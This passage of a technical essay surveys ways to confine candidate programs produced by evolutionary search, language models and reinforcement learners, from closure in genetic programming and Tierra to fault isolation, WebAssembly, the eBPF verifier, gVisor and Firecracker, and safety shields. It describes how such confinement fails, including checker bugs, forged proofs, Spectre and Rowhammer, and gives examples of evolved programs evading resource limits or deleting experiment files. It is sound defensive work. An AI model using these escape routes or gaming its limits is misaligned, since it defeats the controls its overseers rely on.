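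The check is reliable only if the ranges it starts from are accurate. Dick estimated the ranges for a set of ozone measurements from the training data, but much of the test data fell outside them, and some programs gave wildly wrong answers. Measuring the ranges on the whole data set eliminated that kind of failure. Protected division needs no such estimate because it is defined for every input. It is therefore the better basis for a harmless substrate, and types and range checks can be added to improve the search.

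### Sufficiency

A safe language must also be able to express a solution. Poli and colleagues call a set of functions and inputs *sufficient* if some combination of them solves the problem. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with $x$ and a few constants, can produce only ratios of polynomials. $e^x$ is not one of these, so a search in this language can approximate it but not find it exactly.

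Safety rules can cause the same problem. In one of Dick's tests, the target was $x_1^{x_2}$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The language had exponentials and logarithms but no powers. The natural solution is

$$e^{x_2 \ln x_1},$$

which is exactly right except at $x_1 = 0$, where the logarithm is undefined. Some searches without the range check found this formula or something very close to it. The searches with the check never could, because the range of $x_1$ includes 0. All the same, they did better overall on new data, while unprotected functions without the check failed to produce a meaningful solution in 82 of 100 runs.

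The designer could have added a power function, but only after realising that the problem needed one. Designers can guarantee sufficiency only when theory or experience already shows what a solution could look like, but they can check closure one function at a time without knowing anything about the solution.

### Tierra

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray applied the same idea to an entire computer. His *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a computer simulated in software that runs programs that copy themselves. The programs compete for memory and processor time, random errors change them, and those that succeed in copying themselves spread, without any scorer ranking them.

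Ray's most urgent reason for using a virtual computer was the risk that evolving machine code might produce viruses or worms that kept changing and were hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs are written for a processor that nobody has built, so to the real computer they are data, like the text in a word processor. Ray also thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve, because almost any random change breaks a program.

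Tierra's language has 32 instructions, each encoded in five bits, so every five-bit pattern is legal, as with the multiplexers on Thompson's chip. The instructions do simple arithmetic, move numbers, jump, copy instructions, allocate memory and release a finished copy as a new program. None of them opens a file or controls a device. A jump specifies a short pattern, and the virtual machine searches nearby for the matching one. If it finds none, it sets an error flag and ignores the jump.

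The system rations memory and processor time. All the programs live in one block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each can write only to its own space and one more space for its offspring, but it can read and run its neighbours' code. Parasites soon evolved that had no copying code and used their neighbours' instead. When the block is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts killing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and errors move them up, so faulty programs tend to die sooner.

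Another routine, the slicer, gives each program a short turn on the processor. In one long run, the length of a turn was proportional to the space a program held. One program that evolved had 36 instructions but claimed space for 72, which doubled its processor time. This put the other programs at a disadvantage but did not change the size of the block of real memory.

Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, planned to run Tierra in the background on thousands of volunteers' machines and let its programs travel between them. A program would execute a virtual instruction to send data, but only the simulation software, which does not evolve, would open the connection and pass the data to another copy of Tierra. Hard limits on each program's traffic would stop mutants from flooding the network.

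The *Network Tierra FAQ* adds that the system converts any network address a program requests to the closest matching address of a participating machine. This is closure applied to addresses, since any number a program produces maps to a permitted address.

Sun Microsystems hired an outside security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the plan. Ray gathered machines from several institutions for Shimomura to experiment on during a workshop that year, but Shimomura did not want to do so then (Ray 1995, *A network experiment*). He did warn that somebody might take over the network by introducing hand-written programs that did other work. *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* (Ray 1996) describes one such attempt, which used fast-copying programs meant to crowd out the wild ones and then delete themselves to make room. The self-deletion evolved away before the takeover was complete,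 and the strategy had not worked by June 1996.

The large public network never came about. In *Interview with Tom Ray*, a 2006 interview by the virus writer Second Part To Hell, Ray said he had released the code but doubted that a very large network would produce the burst of complexity he wanted.

### How absolute is "absolute security"?

Ray (1996) claimed in *The Virtual Machine* that the virtual system provides "absolute security" because the programs can run only there. This is true if the interpreter, the software that carries out the virtual instructions, is correct. For example, each virtual processor has a small store for ten numbers. If the interpreter let a program save an eleventh without checking, that number would overwrite whatever the real computer kept next to the store. The interpreter is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the compiler that built it and the machine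 it runs on.

Ray's experiments are weak evidence that the interpreter has no such flaw. The longest run in Ray's paper executed 15 billion instructions. At the usual background rate of one flipped bit per 10,000 instructions, that is about 1.5 million random changes, plus copying errors. If only one particular sequence of ten instructions triggers a flaw, a random sequence of ten matches it with probability $32^{-10}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. Selection can find unlikely sequences if each step towards them helps a program copy itself, but completing only part of an escape sequence brings no such benefit. Askenazi's deliberate attempt was aimed at the other programs, not the interpreter.

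The comparison with data has a similar weakness, because data is harmless only as long as the receiving software never treats part of it as a command. Ray's proposal compared Tierra's traffic to e-mail, on the grounds that even e-mail that people write maliciously does no harm because it is just data.

A correct interpreter doesn't rule out every kind of harm either. Ray expected the travelling programs to sense how much spare processor time each machine had. Because this depends on the user's habits, messages about it could reveal when somebody was away from the computer. *Living Together* (Ray, 1995) is more cautious than the later claim of absolute security. It says that even confined programs are not necessarily harmless, so it is important to restrict the devices they can control.

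### Programs that never stop

A formula made only of arithmetic always finishes, because the interpreter evaluates each node once. A program with loops may run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general test can identify such programs in advance.

Suppose a program $H$ could determine whether any given program halts. Then we could write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$ itself, loops forever if $H$ outputs that $D$ halts, and halts if $H$ outputs that $D$ runs forever. $H$ is wrong about $D$ in either case, so no such $H$ can exist.

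A designer can restrict the language to loops with a fixed number of rounds, which always end. But ten nested loops of 1,000 rounds each take $10^{30}$ steps, or about 30 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

The practical solution is a step limit. The interpreter counts instructions and stops the program after, say, a million. Running a program for a million steps is enough to decide whether it finishes within that limit. The limit also stops some good programs that needed longer, and no general test can identify them.

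Tierra can't require its programs to halt, because a working one copies itself in an endless loop. The slicer interrupts each program so that the others get their turns. Each instruction also has to finish in reasonable time, so Ray limited how far a jump could search for its pattern.

A limit has to cover the resource that could run out. Lehman and colleagues describe a project that used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, with a cap on processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. They also describe a 1997 student competition in tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making a legal move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. A step limit would have stopped the sleeping programs only if it also counted waiting time,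 and the tic-tac-toe players needed a limit on memory.

### Why language models search in ordinary code

In 2008, Poli and colleagues wrote that genetic programming typically evolved programs in small languages designed for the problem, rather than in the general-purpose languages that people use. Newer systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use language models to rewrite ordinary code, often in Python.

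One good reason for the change is that language models have learned from vast amounts of human code and would have much less to draw on in an invented language with 32 instructions. A general-purpose language can also handle any problem that a program can solve, so the designer doesn't have to guess which functions a solution will need. Closure also matters less to the search itself, because a language model can usually change a program without breaking it and can read the error message when it does break, whereas random crossover needs a language in which any combination runs.

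But closure also limited what a program could do. Ordinary languages have no such limit, so a Python program can fail, loop forever, delete files or contact other computers, and a language model may write one that does so by mistake. Lehman and colleagues report that blind evolution produced such a program in a program-repair experiment, where a candidate deleted files belonging to the experiment when it ran.

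## Confining code written in ordinary languages

A candidate written in Python, C or machine code can delete files because it can make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls files, memory, devices and the network, and it normally lets a program do anything the user who started it is allowed to do. Tierra's programs couldn't make system calls because their language had no instruction for them. With an ordinary language, the designer has to impose the limit from outside, either by checking or changing the program before it runs or by controlling what its system calls can reach.

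### Forcing every write into one region

Operating systems usually protect programs from one another by giving each its own memory, with the processor's help. Switching between two such programs is slow, which matters when a trusted program calls an untrusted one many times a second. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) shows how to keep both programs in the same memory by rewriting the untrusted program's instructions.

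Their method gives the untrusted code a region in which every address starts with the same bits. Two extra instructions go in front of each write whose address isn't known in advance. They turn the requested address $a$ into

$$a' = (a \ \text{AND}\ m)\ \text{OR}\ r,$$

where the mask $m$ clears the leading bits and $r$ supplies the region's own. Suppose addresses have eight hexadecimal digits and the candidate's region holds all those that start with 2A. A faulty candidate tries to write to 7F001234, where the optimizer keeps its records. The first instruction leaves 00001234 and the second makes it 2A001234, so the write lands in the candidate's own region. An address that was already in the region comes out unchanged.

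This is closure, as with the network addresses in Tierra. The candidate still has its bug and may corrupt its own data, but the optimizer's records are safe.

A candidate could bypass the two instructions by jumping straight to the write. Wahbe and colleagues prevented this by having the write take its address from a register (a storage slot in the processor) that only the inserted instructions may change. That register holds an address in the region however the program reaches the write. They confined jumps the same way, and they kept the code apart from the data so that a candidate can't overwrite its own instructions. They also replaced any direct system call with a call to a trusted routine, which decides whether to allow it.

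A modified compiler inserts all this, and a separate checker inspects the result when the program loads. The compiler can stay outside the trusted base because the checker rejects the program if the compiler leaves out a mask.

On two processors of the time, Wahbe and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 4.3%, with a worst case of about 13%, when they confined only writes and jumps. Confining reads as well raised the averages to 21.8% and 17.6%. A search on a machine that holds passwords or private data needs to confine reads too. But a call into the region and back took only 1.1 microseconds on one of the machines, compared with 205 for a round trip between two separate programs.

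The method originally suited only processors with simple, regular instructions. Morrisett and a co-author later extended it to Intel processors, whose instructions are more complicated. They judged most of the other earlier schemes either insecure or described in too little detail to inspire confidence.

### WebAssembly and capabilities

*Omniware*, by Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe, shares two authors with the 1993 paper and soon applied the idea to programs that arrive over the web. It describes a system that runs these programs on different kinds of machine and controls precisely which of the host's resources each program can use. Today's most widely used descendant is WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that all major browsers support and that also runs outside them. Compilers can translate C, Rust and many other languages into it. A Python program can also run inside it, on a Python interpreter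 compiled to WebAssembly.

A WebAssembly program's memory is an array of bytes with a declared size limit. The program refers to a byte by its position in the array, never by its address in the real machine, and it stops if it tries to use a position beyond the end. Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues (2022) cite studies that attribute roughly 70% of critical vulnerabilities to memory errors. A C program compiled to WebAssembly keeps its memory errors, but they can corrupt only the program's own array.

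Its control flow is structured, so a jump can go only to the start or end of a block that encloses it. Function calls go to numbered functions, and return addresses are stored where the program can't write. A candidate therefore can't jump into the middle of an instruction sequence and skip a check, which Wahbe and colleagues needed reserved registers to prevent.

WebAssembly has no system calls. A program can reach the outside world only through functions that the host supplies when it loads the program. If the host supplies none, the candidate can only compute and return a result.

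Object capabilities are based on the idea of supplying specific functions instead of general powers. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. Ordinary programs open files by name, and the kernel checks what the *user* may open, so a candidate that needs one data file can usually read all the user's other files too. With capabilities, the designer gives the candidate that one file, already open and read-only, and the candidate can't refer to any others. The designer can also supply a restricted version of a resource, such as a function that adds lines to a log but can't erase them.

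This makes the harm model much easier to check, because the designer can read the list of what each candidate receives. The designer has to judge the list as a whole, because a candidate that can both read a private file and send messages can leak the file, even though it couldn't with only one of those abilities. Plain Python can't enforce capabilities, because a program can get from almost any object to the rest of the interpreter.

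### Checking a program before it runs

Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. These programs, written in a format called eBPF, run with the kernel's own privileges, so an invalid memory write could crash the machine. The kernel therefore analyses each program before it runs, using a component called the verifier.

The verifier goes through the possible paths one instruction at a time. For each register it records the range of possible values and any individual bits whose value is certain. At a branch such as "if $u < 0$, stop", it follows both sides, and on the side that continues it narrows the range of $u$ to zero and above. At each memory access it checks that every address in the range is allowed. It also checks that the program always finishes. If any check fails on any path, the kernel refuses to load the program.

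Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program copies two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first copy may use up to 800 bytes and reports the number used, $u$. The second starts at byte $u$ and may use the $800-u$ bytes that remain. It ends at byte

$$u + (800-u) = 800$$

at the latest, so it always fits. But the verifier tracks the two numbers separately. The start lies between 0 and 800, and so does the length, so by its arithmetic the copy might end at byte 1,600. Dick's interval check had the same weakness.

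A programmer can rearrange rejected code until it passes, but a search would have more trouble. Cai and colleagues note that small changes can cause a rejection even when they leave a program's behaviour the same, so a mutation might improve a candidate and still get it rejected.

### Why a safe checker has to reject good programs

A more precise verifier would accept this example, but still not every safe program. Suppose a verifier always finished and accepted exactly the programs that never write outside their region. Take any program $A$ and build a program $B$ that runs $A$ in a confined interpreter and then, if $A$ halts, writes outside the region. $B$ is safe exactly when $A$ runs forever. By checking $B$, the verifier would therefore determine whether $A$ halts, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program.

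Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. A checker can always finish and never accept a bad program, but then it must reject some good ones. (Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but checking every state of even a small memory is hopeless.)

How much a checker's rejections hinder a search depends on whether the rejected programs have accepted equivalents that are easy to find. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) describes Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a modern successor to the 1993 method. Its checker rejects almost everything that an ordinary compiler produces, but LFI is still much better for a search than a checker alone because it includes a tool that rewrites the offending instructions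 into accepted ones. The rewritten program runs a little slower, but it behaves differently only if the original would have left its region.

### Proofs that travel with the program

Proof-carrying code is another way to reject fewer good programs. The supplier sends a proof that the program is safe along with the program, and the host only checks the proof. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. The host doesn't have to trust the supplier or the tool that found the proof, since a wrong proof fails the check.

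Two recent projects have brought this to eBPF. When the verifier can't establish a safety condition $C$ on a path, it writes down the formula

$$P \wedge \neg C,$$

where $P$ describes what must be true for the program to take that path. The formula expresses that the program gets there and the condition fails. A solver outside the kernel then tries to prove that this is impossible. In the buffer example, $P$ is $0 \le u \le 800$ and $C$ is $u + (800-u) \le 800$. The proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Most of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and the decisive one cancels $u$ against $-u$.

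Cai and colleagues report that such proofs have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject. Checking a proof usually takes about 12 or 13 microseconds, which is fast enough for a long search. Finding the proof is the slow part, and the kernel still rejects a safe program if the solver finds no proof for it.

### A second kernel between the candidate and the host

Python programs written by a language model often rely on a whole operating system, with files, libraries and other programs to call. A designer can allow system calls and control what handles them, instead of restricting the programs' instructions.

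A container is the lightest form of confinement. The host's kernel shows the candidate only selected files, processes and network connections, and may block some system calls. Containers still share that kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and any part the candidate can reach belongs to the trusted base.

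gVisor, an open-source system, puts a second kernel in between. This is an ordinary program, written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors, and it carries out the candidate's system calls itself. If a candidate asks for its process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in a table of its own and the host's kernel never receives the request. Some requests do need the host, such as reading a file that is stored there, and gVisor then makes a limited call of its own. It never passes the candidate's call straight through. To break out, a candidate would need a flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel, which share no code.

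A virtual machine goes further by giving the candidate a complete simulated computer with its own Linux kernel, which the processor keeps separate from the host. Traditional virtual machines were too slow and heavy to start for every small job. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a stripped-down version that Amazon built for its cloud. Its management program has 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a widely used alternative, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Amazon left out devices that cloud programs don't need, such as displays and USB ports. The hosted services E2B and Vercel Sandbox now use Firecracker to run code for AI agents, according to *SideKernel* (2026).

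Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran the same small data-analysis script in products based on these designs, all on a single server, and counted the different system calls that reached the host's kernel. The table combines their counts with overhead figures from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which measured gVisor in a healthcare system, and Lin's *Paper Notes* (2026), which summarises the Firecracker paper.

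| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the candidate's system calls | The host's kernel | gVisor's own kernel | A separate Linux kernel |
| Different calls that reached the host | 62 | 41 | 13 |
| Calls that the filter allows | No filter in the product tested | 84 | 55 |
| Main cost | Little | 2–5 milliseconds per new connection; file reads 20–40% slower | About 125 milliseconds to start; about 3 MB of memory |

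The counts favour Firecracker, but they are a rough measure, because one complicated call can contain more bugs than ten simple ones. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that simulating a device for a virtual machine can be more complex than handling a system call, so virtualization doesn't automatically make a system safer. Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't rank the products overall. Another virtual-machine product they tested had no filter on host calls.

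They also found that security depends heavily on how quickly a product adopts fixes. The self-hosted version of E2B had not changed its default copy of Firecracker for 399 days. A designer who picks the right mechanism can still be running a version with known bugs.

Start-up time matters most for short trials. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that the set-up for a container or small virtual machine can be out of proportion to a 50-millisecond Python run, and aims to start its lighter sandbox in under 10 milliseconds. A longer start-up is acceptable in many searches, though. Amazon reports that one server can start up to 150 Firecracker machines per second. At that rate, starting a fresh machine for each of 250,000 candidates would take about 28 minutes, which adds little to a search where a language model takes seconds to write each candidate.

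### A search over machine code

Some searches run far too many candidates to start a new Firecracker machine for each one. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, which looks for faster versions of short pieces of machine code by making random changes, such as swapping two instructions, changing what an instruction operates on, or replacing an instruction with a different one. Its emulator, a program that imitates the processor, runs just under 500,000 tests per second. With a new Firecracker machine for each test, one second of searching would take almost an hour.

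STOKE usually tests a candidate on 32 inputs and compares the results with those of the original code. The cost $c$ rises by one for each wrong bit. In the phase that looks for speed, a term for the estimated running time is added. If a change raises the cost from $c$ to $c^*$, STOKE still accepts it with probability

$$e^{-\beta(c^*-c)}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

In STOKE, a candidate with ten more wrong bits than the current program replaces it about 37% of the time, which lets the search pass through bad programs on the way to good ones. Because of this, and because one phase starts from random instructions, most of the programs STOKE runs are broken.

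STOKE's sandbox makes candidates harmless to run. For each test, STOKE records which memory addresses the original code used, and the candidate can use only those. If it tries to access another address, the sandbox supplies a zero instead. Reading an undefined register or making an arithmetic error has a similar result. Protected division in genetic programming works in much the same way, returning a default value when the divisor is zero. Candidates also have no loops and at most 50 instructions, so they always finish.

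An illegal memory access adds only one to the cost, the same as a wrong bit. Protecting the computer from such accesses also helps the search, because if they could crash it, STOKE would have to discard every candidate that made one, including those one change away from a good program.

A candidate that passes every test may still be wrong on other inputs, so STOKE sends it to a theorem prover, which tries to show that it always gives the same results as the original. The prover handles fewer than 100 candidates per second, too few to guide the search. When the prover finds an input on which the two programs differ, that input becomes a new test. For a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL, STOKE's version was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than a standard compiler's best, and slightly faster than code that experts had written by hand.

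Schkufza and colleagues try each candidate in a sandbox, which takes little computation, and use a proof, which takes more, to decide whether to accept it. An error in the proof could let a wrong program into use but would not make the search itself dangerous.

### How the guarantees have failed

The most common failure is a mistake in the component that enforces the rule. Early versions of LFI's checker allowed certain instructions that changed registers in ways its designers hadn't expected. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) notes that researchers have found bugs in how the eBPF verifier tracks ranges. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the roughly 5,000-line C proof checker from one of the two eBPF projects. Some proof steps went unchecked, some rules of arithmetic were wrong for numbers of limited size, and some errors let the checker itself misuse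 memory. The researchers could use a forged proof to get the kernel to accept unsafe programs.

Forging a proof takes intent, but a search can hit other checker bugs by chance. Suppose one random program in a billion triggers a flaw. At 500,000 tests per second and 32 tests per candidate, a search would try a billion candidates in less than 18 hours. Thompson's runs lasted weeks, so the fact that no human programmer has ever met a flaw is little reassurance that a search won't.

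A compiler can also break a guarantee after the code has been checked. Linux translates an eBPF program into machine code after the verifier approves it, and WebAssembly systems work similarly. If the translation is wrong, the program that runs differs from the one that was checked. Wahbe and colleagues avoided this by checking the final machine code, which is the better design where practical.

Other failures come from the hardware and can occur even when the software has no mistakes. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work still affects how long later memory accesses take. A program that measures these times can sometimes infer data it was not allowed to read. The best-known leaks of this kind are called Spectre. gVisor offers no general protection against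 them and relies on the host's kernel and hardware. According to its documentation, any code may be able to exploit such leaks, even code in a virtual machine.

Memory chips have a different weakness, known as Rowhammer. They store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charges in a neighboring row and flip its bits. A candidate that accesses only its own memory can therefore still change memory outside it. Error-correcting memory catches many of these flips but not all.

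Leaks and flipped bits both resemble what Thompson saw on his chip, where cells with no connected path to the output still affected it. A sandbox's rules cover which instructions may touch which data, but not the hardware's timing, heat or electrical charge. The safest remedy for leaks is to keep secrets off any machine that runs candidates. Designers can protect important data from flipped bits by storing it only on a different machine.

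### Replacing the trusted parts with proved ones

A more direct remedy for software mistakes is to prove the checker correct. *Software Fault Isolation for Robust Compilation* (2018) lists earlier successes, including a machine-verified checker for Native Client, Google's system for running machine code in the Chrome browser. The newer work covers more of the code actually in use and automates more of the proof.

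Sotoudeh and Yedidia simplified LFI's checker to a list of permitted instructions, which a program may use in any order, and then verified it. Instructions on the processors they studied have 32 bits, so a computer can go through all $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) of them. For each permitted instruction, a solver proved that if the reserved registers hold proper values beforehand, the instruction can't successfully access memory outside the sandbox, and afterwards either the program has stopped or the registers still hold proper values. No sequence of permitted instructions can therefore escape the sandbox, by the same induction that keeps a search in recoverable states.

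The run took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two versions. It found no bugs in the checker but exposed gaps in the written specification. The proof doesn't cover the software that handles a program's requests to the outside, or race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations.

Parts of the eBPF verifier are being formally verified one at a time. A tool called Agni checks the verifier's range tracking during routine tests of new versions. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* presents a new method for multiplying partly known numbers, formalised in a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs), and Linux 6.18 includes this method. Problems still turn up. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a warning about inconsistent ranges in a test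 version of Linux 6.19.

In November 2026, Cai and colleagues published Keel, a replacement for the proof checker in which they had found the 13 bugs. They proved that Keel accepts a proof only if the unsafe case is impossible, that it never misuses memory, and that its running time grows at most linearly with the size of its input. In tests, it rejected the forged proofs and accepted every valid proof that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 more. It was also 1.3 times faster overall.

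The proofs that connect Keel's C code to its specification are about 65,000 lines long. Cai and colleagues developed them with help from Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon. Since the proof assistant Lean checks every step, the result doesn't depend on the AI tools being right. Keel still depends on the C compiler, on a correct description of how the kernel behaves, and on the eBPF verifier, which generates the formula that each proof has to refute.

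## Blocking dangerous actions when the system's behaviour is known

A sandbox always lets a candidate write only inside its own region, whatever the candidate did before. A fixed rule like this cannot protect a car, because pressing the accelerator is harmless on an empty road but disastrous just in front of a wall. Removing every action that could ever cause a crash would leave a driving language with no actions. One solution is to check the state before allowing an action, as with the "move ahead" instruction that does nothing at the edge of a precipice.

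The problem is most pressing in reinforcement learning. At each step, the learner observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many steps, it adjusts its policy (the rule that turns states into actions) to collect more reward. Each action is a candidate. Early in training the policy is close to random, so a learner controlling a real robot tries nearly random actions on expensive equipment.

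### Computing the safe set

Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 15 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller chooses an acceleration every half second. If the car were one metre from the wall at the same speed, it would still be undamaged, but it could not stop in time. A designer therefore needs to know the safe set, which contains only the states where damage is still avoidable.

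A computer can find it by elimination. Let $S_0$ be all the undamaged states, and let $T(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. Each round keeps only the states with at least one action that is sure to lead to a state still on the list:

$$S_{n+1} = \{\, s \in S_n : T(s,a) \subseteq S_n \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

The procedure stops when a round deletes nothing. Every remaining state then has an action that leads back into the remaining set, so the system can stay there forever. If the number of states is finite, the procedure eventually stops. It never deletes a state from which the system could have stayed safe.

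For a car at 15 m/s, the first round deletes all distances below 6.9 metres, because the car covers that much in half a second even under full braking. The second round raises the limit to 12.5 metres, and the next four raise it to 16.9, 20, 21.9 and 22.5. There it stays, because 22.5 metres is the car's stopping distance. In general, a car at speed $v$ needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so the safe set consists of the states in which the distance $d$ to the wall is at least $v^2/10$. (This counts a car that comes to rest just touching the wall as undamaged.)

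If the car coasts for half a second, it has 22.5 metres left and needs 22.5 metres to stop, so coasting is safe. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², it has 22.1 metres left and needs 27.2 metres to stop. Accelerating is therefore unsafe, although the crash would come almost two seconds after the action ended.

### Shielding

Once the safe set is known, a shield only has to look up whether an action could leave it. Write $\varphi(s,a)$ for the action that the shield lets through when the learner proposes $a$ in state $s$. For a safe set $S$, the shield guarantees

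$$T(s, \varphi(s,a)) \subseteq S \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and every } a.$$

This is the condition for a harmless substrate, if we count the shield as part of the substrate. The learner can propose any action, and safety does not depend on the learner being correct.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the safe set by solving a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment picks the worst response that the model allows. In one example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Each of the game's 602 states includes the time since the valve last moved. The resulting shield blocks the controller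 from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the valve can close again. Computing the shield took less than a second.

Newer software automates more of the work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model of a small grid world with a single function call and computes the shield once, before training. One of its worlds has a slippery floor near lava, and the shield uses a threshold for the probability of ending up in the lava. Any threshold above zero again lets small risks add up over a long search.

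*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield need not reduce a learner's long-run performance compared with the best safe policy. The result applies to a shield that changes an action only if the action could leave the largest possible safe set. The proof also assumes that training starts inside this set, that rewards are bounded and that the world's rules don't change. Under these conditions, any learning algorithm stays safe throughout training, and any algorithm that would normally converge still does. The final policy, run with the same shield, does as well as the best policy that never risks damage, though an unsafe policy might score higher. Real shields are usually stricter, because computing the largest safe set is often impractical.

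### Barrier functions and backup plans

A *control barrier function* replaces the table of safe states with a formula. It is a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, $h = d - v^2/10$ works, which is the distance to spare after an emergency stop. At the start it equals 7.5 metres. The controller may then use only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -k\,h(s),$$

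where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the car, $\dot h = -v(1 + a/5)$, where $a$ is its acceleration. At 15 m/s with 7.5 metres to spare, the inequality becomes $a \le 2.5k - 5$. If $k$ is 1 per second, the car already has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, while if $k$ is 2 per second it can still coast. A smaller $k$ makes the car brake earlier and more gently.

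When the learner proposes an action that breaks the inequality, the controller looks for the nearest one that satisfies it:

$$\min_{a} \; \lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,a) \ge -k\,h(s).$$

A computer can solve this quickly if the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does here. Finding $h$ is harder, especially when obstacles move. The inequality also assumes that the controller can react continuously. With $k = 3.2$, it would permit the acceleration of 3 m/s² at the start, but a car that held this for half a second would then have 5.1 metres less than it needed to stop.

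A *predictive safety filter* needs only a small set of states in which the system can certainly remain safe, such as a car at rest, and a plan for getting there, rather than a description of the whole safe set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. At each decision, the filter looks for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed action, avoids damage throughout and ends in that set. It carries out the first action and keeps the rest as a backup. If it finds no new sequence at the next decision, it continues with the backup, so it always has a safe plan.

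For the car, the filter finds a plan that coasts for half a second and then brakes for three seconds, but none that begins by accelerating. A plan that begins by coasting takes seven steps, so a filter that looks only six steps ahead would force full braking immediately, although coasting is safe. Looking further ahead permits more actions but requires more computation for every decision.

### What to do with a blocked action

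The substrate can handle an unsafe action in three ways. *Masking* removes unsafe actions from the learner's options before it chooses. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe choice for some safe action, such as a random one or an emergency stop, and *projection* swaps it for the nearest safe action. For example, if a learner controlling a car selects an unsafe acceleration of 3 m/s², projection makes the car coast, while an emergency stop makes it brake at 5 m/s².

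Krasowski and colleagues compared the three on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each run with ten random seeds. None of the protected learners broke the safety rules, while unprotected ones still did after training had levelled off. Protected learners also learned about as fast as unprotected ones, or faster. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the best average reward on the drone and required the fewest interventions.

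Projection did worse partly because it puts the system at the edge of what is safe. After the car coasts, full braking is the only safe action left. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect when a few unsafe proposals in a row left very few safe actions to choose from. They also found that small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization without a solution. They recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

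Projection also hides information from the learner. If the car proposes to accelerate at 1, 2 or 3 m/s², it coasts each time and gets the same reward, so the learner can't tell that 1 was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Another option is to build the projection into the policy, so that the learner can calculate how its proposals affect the corrected action. With suitable penalties, this matched or beat the simpler approach of treating the projection as part of the environment, for policies that choose actions without randomness, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computation. Without penalties, some training runs failed to converge. The simpler approach is therefore the better starting point.

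Designers also have to choose which action the learner trains on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises including the action that ran as well as the one proposed. Krasowski and colleagues found that this helped with projection but hurt with replacement, perhaps because a replacement often differs greatly from anything the policy would have chosen.

Masking avoids these complications because every action the learner chooses is carried out. It suits problems with a short list of possible actions. The learner must also ignore masked actions when it estimates the value of future states, or a state might look attractive because of an action the mask would never allow. In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026), a learner controlling a simulated hypersonic aircraft may use only actions whose next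 state stays in a precomputed safe set, and it values each future state using only the actions permitted there.

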